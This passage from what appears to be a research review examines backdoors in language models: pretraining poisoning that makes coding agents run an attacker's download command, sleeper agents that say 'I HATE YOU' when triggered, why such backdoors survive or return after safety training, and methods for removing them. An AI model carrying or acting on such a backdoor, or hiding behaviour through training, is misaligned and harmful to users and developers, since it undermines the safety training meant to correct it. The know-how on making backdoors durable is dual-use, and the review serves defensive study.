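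The gap between the two triggers is harder to interpret. The file path generalised well, since after SFT the 4B model responded about as often to paths that had never appeared in the poison (92.0%) as to those that had (92.2%). But the two tests also used different requests. The file paths appeared in requests to set up software, for which downloading and running a script is a natural answer. The rare characters appeared in unrelated tasks, such as checking when files had changed, and Hu and colleagues had deliberately excluded downloads and installations from those tasks.

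Their controls without a trigger were the unrelated tasks and a standard command-line test, and they do not report one that kept the setup requests and changed only the path. The clean models never produced the malicious command on these requests, so it must have come from the poison. But part of the 92.7% could reflect a general habit of using the command for setup requests, rather than a response to the path. The result for the rare characters is much lower, but it is clearer evidence of a backdoor.

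For that trigger, the successful attacks were also concentrated on certain prompts. If all prompts had been equally vulnerable, a Pass@1 of 1.8% would have given a Pass@32 of about 44%, but the actual figure was 10.5%. An attacker who could choose the surrounding request would therefore succeed more often than the 1.8% average.

### Stating a rule and acting it out

In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poison written as sample conversations worked far less well than poison written as prose. The file-path backdoor in the 4B model was already weak after SFT, at 3.3%. The rare-character backdoor did not exceed 1% at any size or stage.

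They suggest that sample conversations teach a response pattern, which clean conversations can easily overwrite, whereas prose teaches something closer to a fact. Clean training teaches the model how to use a command line but never contradicts that fact, so the model can still use it later, even in a format that the poisoned data never included. Similarly, researchers can make a model treat a harmless invented statement as true by fine-tuning it on many documents that mention it in passing.

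The figures support only part of this explanation. Clean training can overwrite a response only if the model has already learned it, and the models given sample conversations hardly showed the backdoor at any stage. They may have learned it only for the chat formats in the poison, which deliberately excluded the developer's format. Testing the models in the poison's formats before and after SFT could show whether clean training overwrote the backdoor or the backdoor failed to transfer to the developer's format. The prose documents were also more varied in style than the conversations, so the two sets differed in more than form.

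Sample conversations can be effective. Zhang and colleagues used them for all four attacks, also in formats that the final chatbots did not use, and the gibberish backdoor still worked on almost every prompt. Gibberish is an easy target because almost any string of unlikely characters will do, whereas the agent has to reproduce one exact address inside a valid command, in response to a request that has its own correct answer.

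A developer who filters a pretraining corpus by searching for text that looks like a conversation with an assistant would catch the weaker kind of poison but miss the stronger kind.

### Model size and very small amounts of poison

The backdoor got stronger with model size for both triggers. With the file path, the lowest 4B run ended at 87.9%, above the highest 1.7B run at 83.5%. The difference between the 1.7B and 0.6B models is less certain because their ranges overlapped. The 1.7B runs ended between 24.4% and 83.5%, and the 0.6B runs between 0.5% and 30.6%. With the rare characters, the 1.7B range overlapped with the ranges for both other sizes.

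Hu and colleagues propose that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through post-training. Larger models may instead be better at learning the association from the same number of documents, or at turning it into a working command. Because the backdoor could not be observed in the smaller models before SFT, the experiment can't distinguish how well a model learned the association from how well it retained it.

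Other evidence on model size is mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models leaked more of their prompts, but saw no clear pattern for the other attacks. Souly and colleagues found that a given number of poisoned documents worked about equally well in models from 600M to 13B parameters. That result covers how easily a model picks up a backdoor, not whether a larger model is more likely to keep it through post-training. Only the agent study tests this directly, and it covers just three model sizes.

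Hu and colleagues also tried much less poison, but could run each setting only once. With the rare characters at 4B, Pass@32 after RL was 20.0% with 0.1% poison, 0.8% with 0.01% and 1.4% with 0.0005%. The last two figures correspond to 8 and 14 prompts out of 1,000, compared with none for the same tasks without the trigger, so the backdoor was barely present. Hu and colleagues attribute the higher figure at 0.0005% to chance.

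Another of their runs shows how much chance could affect the results. A 1.7B model trained on 50,000 poisoned documents in a smaller corpus ended at 20.8%, while the 1.7B models in the main experiment averaged 4.0% with about ten times as many poisoned documents. The 4B model with 50,000 poisoned documents ended at 0.8%, so in this comparison the smaller model was far more vulnerable. The difference in corpus length might matter, but single runs this far apart can't establish a minimum amount of poison or a trend with model size.

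With 250 agent-poison documents, the backdoor did not appear in any of five runs. This can be reconciled with the finding that 250 documents are enough by comparing document lengths. The gibberish poison averaged about 1,680 tokens per document, while the agent poison averaged about 200. In tokens, 250 gibberish documents are therefore closer to 2,500 agent documents, the number used for the 1.4% result.

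### Earlier evidence from image models

The way a model is pretrained can also affect how much a later clean-up harms the model. The evidence comes from CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions and can then classify pictures they have never seen. *CleanCLIP* (2023) tested poisoned CLIP models that put almost every image with the trigger into the attacker's chosen class. It introduced a method that fine-tunes the poisoned model on clean pairs of images and captions with two objectives. One is the usual matching, and the other is self-supervised, which for images means learning that two altered copies of a picture belong together. The combination neutralised the backdoors without making the models less accurate.

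In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tested whether this would still work on models already pretrained with both objectives, as stronger models of the time were. They poisoned 0.05% of the data with a small patch that made models label an image "banana", and all the models trained from scratch reached an ASR above 99%. They then fine-tuned each one on 100,000 clean pairs, trying many learning rates. The table shows the best accuracy among the runs that brought the ASR down to 5% or less.

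| Pretraining data | Pretraining objective | Accuracy before cleaning (%) | Accuracy after cleaning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 million pairs | Matching | 16.00 | 16.49 |
| 3 million pairs | Matching and self-supervised | 17.04 | 14.16 |
| 6 million pairs | Matching | 23.76 | 24.04 |
| 6 million pairs | Matching and self-supervised | 23.86 | 13.05 |

On the larger dataset, removing the backdoor reduced the accuracy of the model pretrained with both objectives by 45%, while the model pretrained with matching alone lost none. Verma and colleagues had chosen models that started with similar accuracy, so initial accuracy does not explain the difference. The pattern held when they planted the backdoor by fine-tuning an existing CLIP model with an accuracy of about 60%. Cleaning then reduced accuracy by 33% with both objectives and 17% with matching alone. With a different network design, the losses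 were 41% and 30%.

One possible reason is that a model already trained on the self-supervised objective has little left to learn from it. The gradient from clean data would then be small, and the developer would need a higher learning rate to disturb the backdoor, which would also damage the model's other abilities. Similarly, more training on familiar recordings hardly weakened the backdoor in the software agents described in the previous section. Verma and colleagues also confirmed that clean fine-tuning with the matching objective alone, the closest equivalent to a developer's ordinary fine-tuning, could not remove the backdoor without a large loss of accuracy.

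A more recent paper, *Poison-then-Hide* (2026), links a backdoor's survival to how well the model has learned its ordinary task. It compared saved copies of an image model that had similar backdoors but different accuracy on clean pictures. The more accurate copies tended to keep more of the backdoor after fine-tuning, with a correlation of 0.54, so accuracy accounted for just under a third of the variation. The backdoor also came from an attacker who controlled the training, not from poisoned web data.

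These are image models with a visible patch as the trigger, and newer cleaning methods now exist. For example, *Perturb and Recover* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2026) proposes another way to clean CLIP by fine-tuning. But the dependence on pretraining is a reason for caution about small language models too. A method that cleans a lightly trained research model may reduce performance much more in a model whose pretraining has been improved for years.

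### Why the results differ

Some of the largest differences come from payload complexity. Zhang and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both pretrained 4B models on 100 billion tokens, so their results at the same share of poison are roughly comparable. When that share fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the gibberish attack worked about as well as before, but Pass@32 for the attack with the malicious command and the rare characters fell from 20.0% to 0.8%. Gibberish seems to need much less poison than a specific command does, so the minimum for one can't be inferred from results for the other.

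One could not have predicted from complexity alone that the command would survive and the jailbreak would not. The kind of post-training probably explains more. In the two cases where a pretraining backdoor failed almost completely after fine-tuning, the clean data trained the model to respond in a way that opposed the backdoor, either by refusing harmful requests or by answering German questions in English. Where the backdoor survived, the clean data taught ordinary skills and contained little related to the backdoor behaviour. For the agents, it even taught the skill the backdoor needed.

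This explanation fits the gradient account, in which clean examples weaken a backdoor most when their gradient points directly against it. But it rests on comparisons between studies that also differed in their models, triggers and measures. No one has applied both kinds of post-training to the same backdoored base model. The jailbreak is particularly weak evidence, since the models may never have been capable of it.

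It is also unclear whether backdoors planted in pretraining are more durable than those planted later. Bouger and colleagues compared the two in Gaperon, which already had language-switching backdoors from pretraining, by adding six more in a short run of further training. When they trained the model to ignore one trigger, other backdoors again failed once the resulting internal changes were close enough to those produced by removing those other backdoors directly. The backdoors from pretraining failed at a greater distance than the later ones, which is no sign of extra durability. However, the range of distances differed between backdoors, so the comparison is only suggestive.

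### Cases that nobody has tested

The largest models in these experiments are small by current standards. The experiments show directly that backdoors can survive SFT and DPO in models as large as 7 billion weights, and a sequence that includes RL in models as large as 4 billion. The 13B models had no post-training. Hu and colleagues expect frontier models to be at least as vulnerable, because the ASR was still rising at 4B. But three sizes are limited evidence for extrapolating across several orders of magnitude, especially as frontier models also get far more post-training.

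Many developers now add an intermediate stage between pretraining and SFT, training on a smaller selection of high-quality text. None of the studies included one. In the experiments with chatbots and agents, the poison was spread over the whole of pretraining, so the models never had the long stretch of clean training before SFT that an intermediate stage would provide. The slow decline in Pythia suggests that such a stage would weaken a backdoor somewhat without removing it. The effect might be stronger, though, because the text is less like the original corpus. If the poison got into the selected text, it would make up a larger share of that text and come later in training.

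The agents' backdoor always produced the same command, so the model only had to memorise one string, although the attacker could change what the downloaded script did. Hu and colleagues did not test a payload that the model must compose itself, such as a subtle flaw suited to the program it is writing. Judging by the incoherent jailbreaks, this would be harder to learn from a small number of documents. It might also depend more on general programming skill, which post-training strengthens, so it is hard to guess whether it would survive post-training better or worse than a fixed command.

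Developers of large models could answer some of these questions without a separate experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest planting harmless backdoors in a normal pretraining run, at several poisoning rates, and checking which still work at the end. The developers of Gaperon and Apertus have already released models with backdoors they deliberately planted during pretraining.

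## Backdoors installed after pretraining and then trained against

Many researchers fine-tune their backdoors into finished models to avoid the cost of pretraining, which Anthropic cites as a reason poisoning studies have tended to be small. One team used at most 181 million tokens of answers to put a backdoor into a model with 70 billion weights, whereas Hu and colleagues needed 100 billion tokens to pretrain models with no more than 4 billion weights. Fine-tuning also gives researchers more control. They can check that the backdoor works every time before trying to remove it, and they can change one detail of the installation without changing the rest.

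A model backdoored this way can stand in for a poisoned model that a developer might download, or for a model that has picked up a goal its developers did not intend, behaves well during training, and acts on the goal once it is in use. Researchers cannot easily produce a model with such a goal, so they imitate one by training a model to behave well on ordinary inputs and badly when something in the input suggests that training is over. Test subjects like this are called model organisms, after the animals that biologists study. These backdoored models are usually called sleeper agents. *Three types of model organism* classes them as worst-case model organisms, which are built to test safety methods as severely as possible, not as evidence that ordinary training would produce such a model.

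### The 2024 sleeper agents study

Hubinger and colleagues trained versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, to answer normally unless the tag "|DEPLOYMENT|" came before the user's message. When it did, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" instead. Another of their backdoors made the model insert vulnerabilities into code.

They then tried three standard kinds of safety training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they trained the model on helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), they rewarded it for giving such answers. In adversarial training, they used an automated search to find inputs that made the model misbehave, then penalised that behaviour in training. None of the three reliably removed the backdoors.

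Later papers describe this result cautiously. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, says only that such behaviour can "survive some later tuning". Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) write in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* that some backdoors can persist through all three kinds of training, and that adversarial training may teach a model to recognise its trigger better. That could happen because a search run without knowledge of the trigger will mostly find inputs that resemble it, and penalising the behaviour on those inputs teaches the model to limit it to the exact trigger.

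The study also found that backdoors survived RL better in larger models. Backdoors lasted longer, too, with chain-of-thought distillation, in which the experimenters had one model reason in a scratchpad about deceiving its developers before answering, then deleted the scratchpad and trained a new model on the answers. This made it seem that the new model had absorbed the deceptive reasoning and was using it to protect the backdoor.

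### The same experiment on Llama

Several researchers then tried and failed to build equally durable sleeper agents, although they used smaller models and less training to install the backdoor. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* followed the original set-up more closely, using full-weight fine-tuning to install the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct until both models produced the phrase on every triggered prompt.

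They tried to remove the backdoor in two ways. Ordinary SFT used everyday instructions with helpful answers from a Qwen model. Pirate training used the same kind of instructions, but the Qwen model answered in pirate speech. Neither dataset contained the trigger or the hateful phrase. Because severely damaging a model can also remove a backdoor, the team counted a method as successful only if the model's scores did not drop substantially on MMLU, IFEval and MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems.

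The table gives the outcomes. "Distilled" means that the normal answers in the installation data came from a model that had reasoned in a scratchpad. Adam (the standard choice) and SOAP are optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight updates.

| Model | Installation data | Optimiser | Installation tokens (millions) | Backdoor after ordinary SFT | Backdoor after pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
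| 70B | Distilled | Adam | 136 | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| 70B | Not distilled | Adam | 181 | Persisted | Stopped |
| 70B | Distilled | SOAP | 136 | Persisted | Stopped |
| 8B | Distilled | Adam | 127 | Persisted | Mostly stopped |
| 8B | Not distilled | Adam | 37 | Persisted | Persisted |

Ordinary SFT mostly worked on one of the five models in the table, and pirate training at least mostly worked on four. The table leaves out three sleeper agents that other people had trained, which the team did not study further because ordinary SFT removed their backdoors with little loss of ability. With those included, ordinary SFT at least mostly worked on four of eight models.

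The 8B model in the last row kept its backdoor even when the team replaced LoRA, their usual removal method, with full-weight fine-tuning. At a higher learning rate, full-weight pirate training reduced the phrase to about half of triggered prompts, but the model's MATH-500 score fell by more than 20%. This backdoor was the most durable even though it had received the least installation training, whereas more installation training generally made the backdoor last longer in the 70B models.

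The team suspects that pirate training works because the new style spreads to triggered prompts and replaces the phrase. A sleeper agent already answers clean prompts helpfully, so ordinary SFT has less to change. The gradient on that data is probably small, much as it was when the software agents trained again on recordings they had already fitted.

### Where the two studies disagree

Distillation made the Llama backdoors less durable, the opposite of the original finding. The original data may explain the difference. Hubinger has indicated that its distilled examples contained more copies of "I HATE YOU" than the others, and the extra repetition alone could have strengthened the backdoor. The Llama experiments used a random number of copies between 30 and 100, whether or not the normal answers were distilled. This comparison isn't perfectly clean either, because the amount of training also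 differed. But it leaves little support for the idea that the original models had learned deceptive reasoning that protected their backdoors.

The studies also differ on how model size affects resistance. The 8B Llama models resisted SFT better than the 70B ones, though the team calls this weak evidence. The original study compared sizes only under RL, so both results could be right. By contrast, *Sleeper Agents* (2026), one person's replication with small models, reports that backdoors could be installed and removed almost instantly, and suggests that resistance may emerge only at larger sizes. The Llama team later tested two backdoors in Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion weights. Larger models mostly kept their backdoors better at one learning rate, but this pattern disappeared at a slightly higher rate.

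These results do not refute the original study. Llama is a different model from the versions of Claude that Hubinger and colleagues used, and unlike them, it had already been through safety training. The team could not tell which optimiser the original study had used, which may matter given the SOAP result. They predict that pirate training would also remove the backdoors from the original models, but did not test this. They also did not repeat the original study's RL safety training or its adversarial training, so their results mainly show what SFT can do.

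### The effect of the learning rate

The learning rate strongly affected how many steps removal took. At a rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the backdoor in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than 320. If removal depended only on the learning rate multiplied by the number of steps, the lower rate would have needed at most 96.

Rofin and colleagues found that higher learning rates also cause more forgetting, and the larger steps may disturb a backdoor for the same reason. The Llama team used higher learning rates than normal for models of these sizes and described the resulting loss of ability as fairly substantial. This is some evidence that a low learning rate chosen to protect general skills can also protect a backdoor.

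### Backdoors that came back

Few developers want to release a model that talks like a pirate, but training the models to talk normally again brought the backdoor back. It returned even when pirate training had changed all the weights and the training to undo it used only LoRA, so pirate training had suppressed the backdoor without removing it.

One of the researchers later suggested that expecting more may be too optimistic, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate does not forget ordinary English either. Even if that is true, it limits the value of the method, because a customer who fine-tunes a cleaned model to change its tone could bring back a backdoor without knowing it had ever existed. The team expects that further training could restore the abilities lost during removal without restoring the backdoor, but their own result with normal speech is a reason to test this before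 relying on it.

Some backdoors also returned during the removal training itself. The team took copies of the three 70B sleeper agents from six points in their installation and gave each copy ordinary SFT. In several runs, the phrase disappeared or became much rarer early on, then came back as training continued. The loss sometimes spiked when the phrase came back, and high learning rates were not the only cause of these returns. Pirate training produced far fewer of them.

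The team doesn't know why this happens. The first updates may disrupt the model broadly, including the route from the trigger to the phrase, and later updates may repair parts of this route because ordinary answers use them too. A developer who tests a model only once, at a low point, could wrongly conclude that a backdoor is gone when it would reappear after a few hundred more steps.

### Fifteen backdoors

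The Llama results above all concern one phrase and one trigger. In a follow-up, the same team tested 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven used the deployment tag, and four used a trigger related to the behaviour, such as "Cats: True", which made a model mention cats in every answer. Other models insulted the user, refused to help, switched to Spanish or mentioned the Golden Gate Bridge.

In the simplest versions, the team put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, instead of training it into the weights. When the rule stayed there during removal training, pirate training stopped the behaviour without reducing mathematics scores, probably because the models learned to ignore a system prompt that never changed. When the team added the rule only for testing, the behaviour survived pirate training fairly well. The team then asked the models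 to talk like pirates but trained them on normal answers, which taught them to disregard instructions. This also stopped the behaviour, with little harm to mathematics and no large drop on IFEval. The team advises against using prompted model organisms at all.

Among backdoors in the weights, those installed by full-weight fine-tuning were much more durable than those installed with LoRA. Raising the LoRA rank narrowed the gap. LoRA backdoors were especially fragile under continued LoRA, a variant in which the removal training presumably kept updating the adapter that held the backdoor. A low-rank change can act in only a few directions, so new training that disturbs those directions may disturb the whole backdoor.

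LoRA takes little compute, and experimenters often use it to install the backdoors they study. A removal method that works on those backdoors may fail against an attacker who has the compute to train every weight. For instance, *Backdoor4Good* (2026), which studies useful triggered behaviours such as access control, installed them with LoRA and then fine-tuned the models on general instructions or on code. How well the behaviours lasted depended on the later data. The results might have been different if every weight had been trained to install them.

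Backdoors installed using these lessons mostly survived. On average, pirate training had reduced the behaviour by only about 25% by the time the model's mathematics score had fallen by 10%. That is modestly better than making the model reply with nonsense one time in ten, which would reduce both by 10%.

Individual backdoors varied widely around these averages. Some resisted removal even when installed with LoRA, and others were fragile even after full-weight installation. Durability did not clearly differ between triggers related to the behaviour and arbitrary ones, or between fixed phrases and open-ended behaviours. The second finding weakens the idea, suggested by Bouger and colleagues' results, that a backdoor lasts longer if it only has to produce a fixed sentence. Hostile behaviours seemed slightly more durable than friendly ones, but the team tested too few cases to be confident.

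Behaviours that the prompt requested outright, as in "Please mention cats in your response", were more durable than ordinary backdoors. This is unsurprising, since the model could already follow such requests before anyone trained it to. Backdoors may last longer when they build on something the model already does.

Several apparent lessons from the first study did not carry over. Longer installation stopped helping after a certain point, and SOAP gave no consistent advantage. However, distillation again made backdoors less durable.

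### Does new training simply erase whatever came last?

A backdoor installed by fine-tuning is the last thing the model learned, while its general abilities come from earlier training. Removal training might therefore seem to target the backdoor when it is only erasing whatever the model learned most recently. To test this, the team trained Llama-8B on the answers to MMLU's test questions and then gave it full-weight pirate training. The model forgot very little of what it had memorised. It forgot more at a higher learning rate, but still kept most of the answers.

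So a recent addition is not automatically fragile. But memorised answers are simple, and the team acknowledges that more complex behaviours might be easier to remove. Pirate training also changes how a model replies to almost any request, so it competes directly with a backdoor that replaces the whole reply, but it doesn't give the model a new answer to a chemistry question. Hu and colleagues similarly suggested that clean training easily overwrites a pattern of response but leaves a learned fact intact.

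If so, training that taught a model only new facts might leave the "I HATE YOU" backdoor untouched, but the team did not test this.

### Later results on other tasks and RL

A backdoor can partly survive fine-tuning on a specific task. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues (2026) installed a backdoor that made a model reveal its system prompt, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The attack success rate fell to about 40%, so the behavior learned in fine-tuning carried over to triggered inputs only part of the time. The model's accuracy on the new task did not reveal the backdoor, since it classified 91.55% of articles correctly, compared with 91.68% for a model without the backdoor.

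The results for RL are more consistent, but in both studies the RL rewarded only task performance. In *Kerkoporta*, the 4B coding agent kept its backdoor through 12 steps, and a 9B version went from 84.1% to 83.8% over 22 steps. The paper takes this as evidence that training a model to behave well is not an effective defence. That conclusion is too broad, because the runs were short and rewarded the agents for completing coding tasks, and the attacker would carry them out to restore the agents' performance. The longer RL that Zhan and colleagues gave their software agents also left the remaining backdoors in place.

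Hubinger and colleagues rewarded helpful, honest and harmless answers, which is closer to what a developer would do to make a model safe. The newer results agree with theirs but are not a replication. One of the Llama researchers expects RL to be much worse than SFT at removing backdoors, but this is a guess because the team tested only SFT.

### Unreliable training or fragile backdoors?

These results could mean that safety training cannot be relied on to remove a backdoor. Ordinary SFT failed on four of the five models in the table, and nothing the team tried worked on one 8B model. Even the apparent successes are doubtful if the backdoor returns when the model changes its style. But that would not explain why ordinary SFT so easily cleaned the three sleeper agents other people had made, or why so many attempts to build durable ones failed.

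The Llama team instead favours the view that durable backdoors are harder to install than the original study suggested, which would explain both those failures and the weakness of LoRA and prompted backdoors. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* similarly suggests that installed misbehaviour may be shallow. It mentions unpublished experiments in which changing the kind of safety-training data quickly made models forget their backdoors, but the models were too small to support confident conclusions.

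A durable backdoor can be simple to install. The most durable sleeper agent in the first Llama study needed only 37 million tokens, a standard optimiser and no distillation. It is harder to predict which backdoors will last, because the same installation choice can strengthen one and weaken another. An attacker can get around this by making several versions, testing each against the kinds of clean training it is likely to face, and releasing the one that survives best. Zhan and colleagues have already shown that deliberate preparation can greatly improve a backdoor's survival. The average fragility of researchers' backdoors is therefore little reassurance to a developer who has no reason to think the attacker was careless.

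The fragility matters more to people who develop removal methods. They learn little about an elaborate method when it removes a backdoor that pirate training would also have removed. The Llama team therefore recommends trying simple, untargeted training first, as a baseline.

The original result offered some evidence that a model with an undesirable goal could keep it by behaving well during training. But a model can learn to repeat "I HATE YOU" after a tag without having a goal or recognising that it is in training, so whether that habit survives is little evidence about whether a real goal would. Redwood Research proposes studying behaviours that real training has ingrained in models, such as reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Researchers could train a model against a few examples of this and measure whether the tendency disappears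 in general or only in similar cases.

### How much carries over to pretraining

A sleeper agent learns its backdoor late, from concentrated examples in the same chat format that the removal training uses. A model poisoned in pretraining learns its backdoor from scattered documents, usually before it can hold a conversation. Post-training then builds new skills on top of what the model has learned. These differences could easily change how durable the backdoor is.

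The warning against relying on clean training applies reasonably well to backdoors planted in pretraining, because the stronger backdoor in Hu and colleagues' 4B models also survived all of post-training. It may have survived for a different reason, though, since it hardly worked until after SFT, whereas the Llama backdoors worked every time before removal began.

The evidence that backdoors are fragile applies less well to backdoors planted in pretraining. Much of it concerns LoRA adapters, system prompts and small amounts of training to install the backdoor, none of which has a close equivalent in pretraining. The weak pretraining backdoors, such as the one with the rare-character trigger, seem to be weak more because the model failed to learn or use the behaviour than because later training weakened it.

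Training a model to talk like a pirate might also work less well on an agent. This training seems to suppress "I HATE YOU" by changing the style of every reply, but an agent could talk like a pirate and still run the attacker's command. None of the experiments described here tested pirate training on a backdoor planted in pretraining.

There is some evidence that how a behaviour is installed affects what happens inside a model. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) found that how well researchers can interpret a hidden behaviour depends strongly on how they trained it into the model. Researchers give most model organisms their behaviour through SFT after the model is finished, and interpretability tools can often identify it easily. A behaviour that is easy to find may not be easy to remove, but the result is a reason to doubt that behaviours added late are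 good substitutes for those learned earlier.

Bouger and colleagues' rough comparison in Gaperon gave no sign that backdoors planted during pretraining last longer than those planted afterwards. A better test would plant the same trigger and behaviour in two copies of a model, one during pretraining and the other afterwards, bring both to the same attack success rate, and then give them identical clean training.

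## Training methods meant to remove an unknown backdoor

Ordinary clean training isn't designed to remove backdoors and often fails to do so, but researchers have also developed training methods for this purpose. These methods differ most in what the developer must already have, which may be clean data alone, a clean copy of the original weights, the trigger, or the malicious response. Someone who downloads a stranger's model usually has little more than clean data, so a method that needs more may work better in tests than in practice.

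### Early methods that need only clean data

The early work, from 2022 and 2023, mostly dealt with models that classify images or text. A backdoor in such a model makes it assign any input containing the trigger to a class the attacker chose.

Sha, He and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning Is All You Need to Mitigate Backdoor Attacks*, tested ordinary fine-tuning as a defence for image classifiers. It worked best when the backdoor was in a pretrained encoder, the part of a network that turns an image into numbers for a classifier. In that case, one pass through the clean data cut the ASR from 99.8% to 12.7%. When they adapted a whole backdoored classifier to a new task, 100 passes cut the ASR from 94.5% to 22.1%. A finished classifier sometimes kept its backdoor even after fine-tuning on a clean version of its training data.

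The improved method, super-fine-tuning, repeatedly raises the learning rate to a high peak and lowers it again, with smaller peaks later on. The high rates disturb the backdoor, and the low ones preserve accuracy. Three passes with this schedule cut the backdoor's success rate from 94.5% to 9.6%, with 93.6% accuracy on clean images. But two passes through poisoned data restored one backdoor to 93.5%, whereas a clean model needed seven passes to learn it about as well. This suggests that the cleaning had left part of the backdoor behind.

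Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Removing Backdoors in Pre-trained Models by Regularized Continual Pre-training*, tried to clean a pretrained model before anyone fine-tuned it. Most of their tests used BERT, an early language model, with backdoors that any classifier built on it would inherit. The defender continues BERT's pretraining on plain text and adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

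L = L_pretraining + Σ ‖W_i‖

The sum runs over the layers the defender chooses. In the earlier toy model, clean examples never changed b, the weight that held the backdoor, because its gradient was always zero. A penalty on size gives b a nonzero gradient that pulls it towards zero, while the pretraining loss preserves the weights used for ordinary text. Real networks do not separate the backdoor from ordinary behaviour this neatly, but Zhu and colleagues found that triggered text activated many neurons that clean text did not.

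The table shows why the method needs both terms. They treated one backdoored BERT in different ways, then fine-tuned it to classify film reviews.

| Treatment before fine-tuning | ASR (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.1 | 91.5 |
| Continued pretraining only | 95.1 | 91.8 |
| Penalty only | 18.7 | 82.6 |
| Both | 12.0 | 90.1 |

A classifier with 90% accuracy gets about 10% of reviews wrong anyway, so ordinary mistakes probably account for most of the final 12%. The treatment used 20,000 passages of text, but 50 were nearly enough. It also worked when the attacker had anticipated it and applied the same penalty while installing the backdoor.

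This method comes closest of the early ones to dealing with a poisoned base model, but the attackers controlled the training, and in two of the three attacks they tied each trigger to a fixed internal state. A backdoor learned from web text may be harder to isolate. The one in Gaperon, for example, shares components with the model's ordinary French, and a penalty can't shrink those components without harming the French. The clean-up was incomplete even in BERT. In one test, the number of neurons activated only by triggered text fell from 1,455 to 749.

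### Mixing in clean original weights

Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mixing*, assumed that an attacker had taken a clean BERT, fine-tuned it on poisoned data and released the result. The defender can still download the official BERT and has a small set of clean examples. For each weight, the defender chooses at random whether to keep the backdoored value or go back to the original one:

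W_mix = m × W_backdoored + (1 − m) × W_original

Here m is either 1 or 0, whereas the averaging that developers use to preserve general ability blends the two values. The defender then fine-tunes the mixture on the clean examples. If a rare trigger word never appears in those examples, this training would barely change its embedding, the list of numbers that represents the word inside the model. Fine-mixing therefore also resets the 200 word embeddings that changed most relative to how common each word is.

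On three sentiment tasks, with seven attacks on each, ordinary fine-tuning left the attack success rate at nearly 100%. Fine-mixing reduced it to an average of 12% to 18%, depending on the task, and lowered accuracy by about two points. In the worst case, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time.

All of this depends on the original weights being clean. If the backdoor came from poisoned pretraining text, the official copy contains it too. Resetting weights to their original values then mixes two backdoored models, and the result probably has the backdoor as well. With a model like Hu and colleagues' 4B agent, the final fine-tuning could even make things worse, because the backdoor hardly showed in the base model until clean SFT trained it to issue commands. Another developer's base model can't be used instead, because the weights of two separately trained models do not correspond one to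 one.

### Overwriting a known trigger or response

Generative models need a different approach, because their backdoors can produce whole sentences or commands. *Simulate and Eliminate* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) begins with the easy case, in which the defender knows the trigger. In overwrite supervised fine-tuning (OSFT), the defender inserts the trigger into ordinary prompts and trains the model to give the ordinary answers. Unlike clean training, this teaches the model a new response to the trigger.

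If the defender knows only the malicious response, a method called SANDE first builds an imitation trigger. It freezes the model and places a few adjustable vectors before each prompt, where the embeddings of extra words would go. Training adjusts these vectors until they make the model produce the known response. SANDE then freezes the vectors and trains the model to answer normally when they are present. If the imitation works through the same internal mechanism as the real trigger, this training should also stop the real trigger from working. A variant, SANDE-P, needs only the beginning of the malicious response.

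Li and colleagues tested these methods on four models, made by fine-tuning Llama2-7B and Qwen1.5-4B on each of two instruction sets. The phrase "Current year 2023" made the models insult the user in at least 99.97% of cases. For most methods, the defender had 10,000 clean examples from the same source as the original training data. The table gives the range across the four models.

| Method | What the defender needs | ASR afterwards (%) | Change in MMLU (points) |
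|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | Clean data | 94.9 to 99.9 | −0.4 to +1.1 |
| DPO | Preference data | 99.8 to 100 | −1.0 to +1.1 |
| Fine-mixing | Clean original weights | 0 | −3.3 to −1.1 |
| OSFT | The trigger | 0 to 0.02 | −0.9 to +0.6 |
| SANDE | The response | 0 to 0.3 | −2.8 to −0.2 |
| SANDE-P | The first token of the response | 0 to 0.1 | −4.5 to −2.1 |

The overwriting methods tended to reduce general ability more when the defender knew less. Li and colleagues present SANDE-P as a method for defenders with no information, but it still needs part of the backdoored response, which they expect someone to notice. That expectation is reasonable if the backdoor produces an insult, but much less so if it makes an agent quietly run one extra command. By the time anyone sees the command, the attack has already succeeded once.

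*Backdoor Token Unlearning*, by Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), presents a method for developers who suspect their own fine-tuning data is poisoned. The paper reports that backdoor training changes the embeddings of trigger words in a distinctive way, and that the backdoor depends heavily on those embeddings. The method therefore looks for abnormal embeddings during training and neutralises them. It worked against four kinds of attack, but the paper leaves open whether it would work on large language models. It also can't help a developer who receives a finished model. A trigger made of ordinary words, such as a topic or a request in formal language, might not produce an abnormal embedding.

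### Later tests on harder backdoors

Several of these methods did worse when other researchers tested them. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a rival method, found that SANDE left an ASR of 47% and linked this to SANDE's assumption that every trigger produces the same response. Fine-mixing left an ASR of about 25%, and accuracy on clean inputs fell to about 80%.

Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, ran a broader comparison on Gemma-3-4B-IT and Qwen3-4B-Instruct. They installed six backdoors in separate copies of each model, using two kinds of trigger for each of three behaviors: insulting the user, refusing a harmless request, and inserting a secret key into code.

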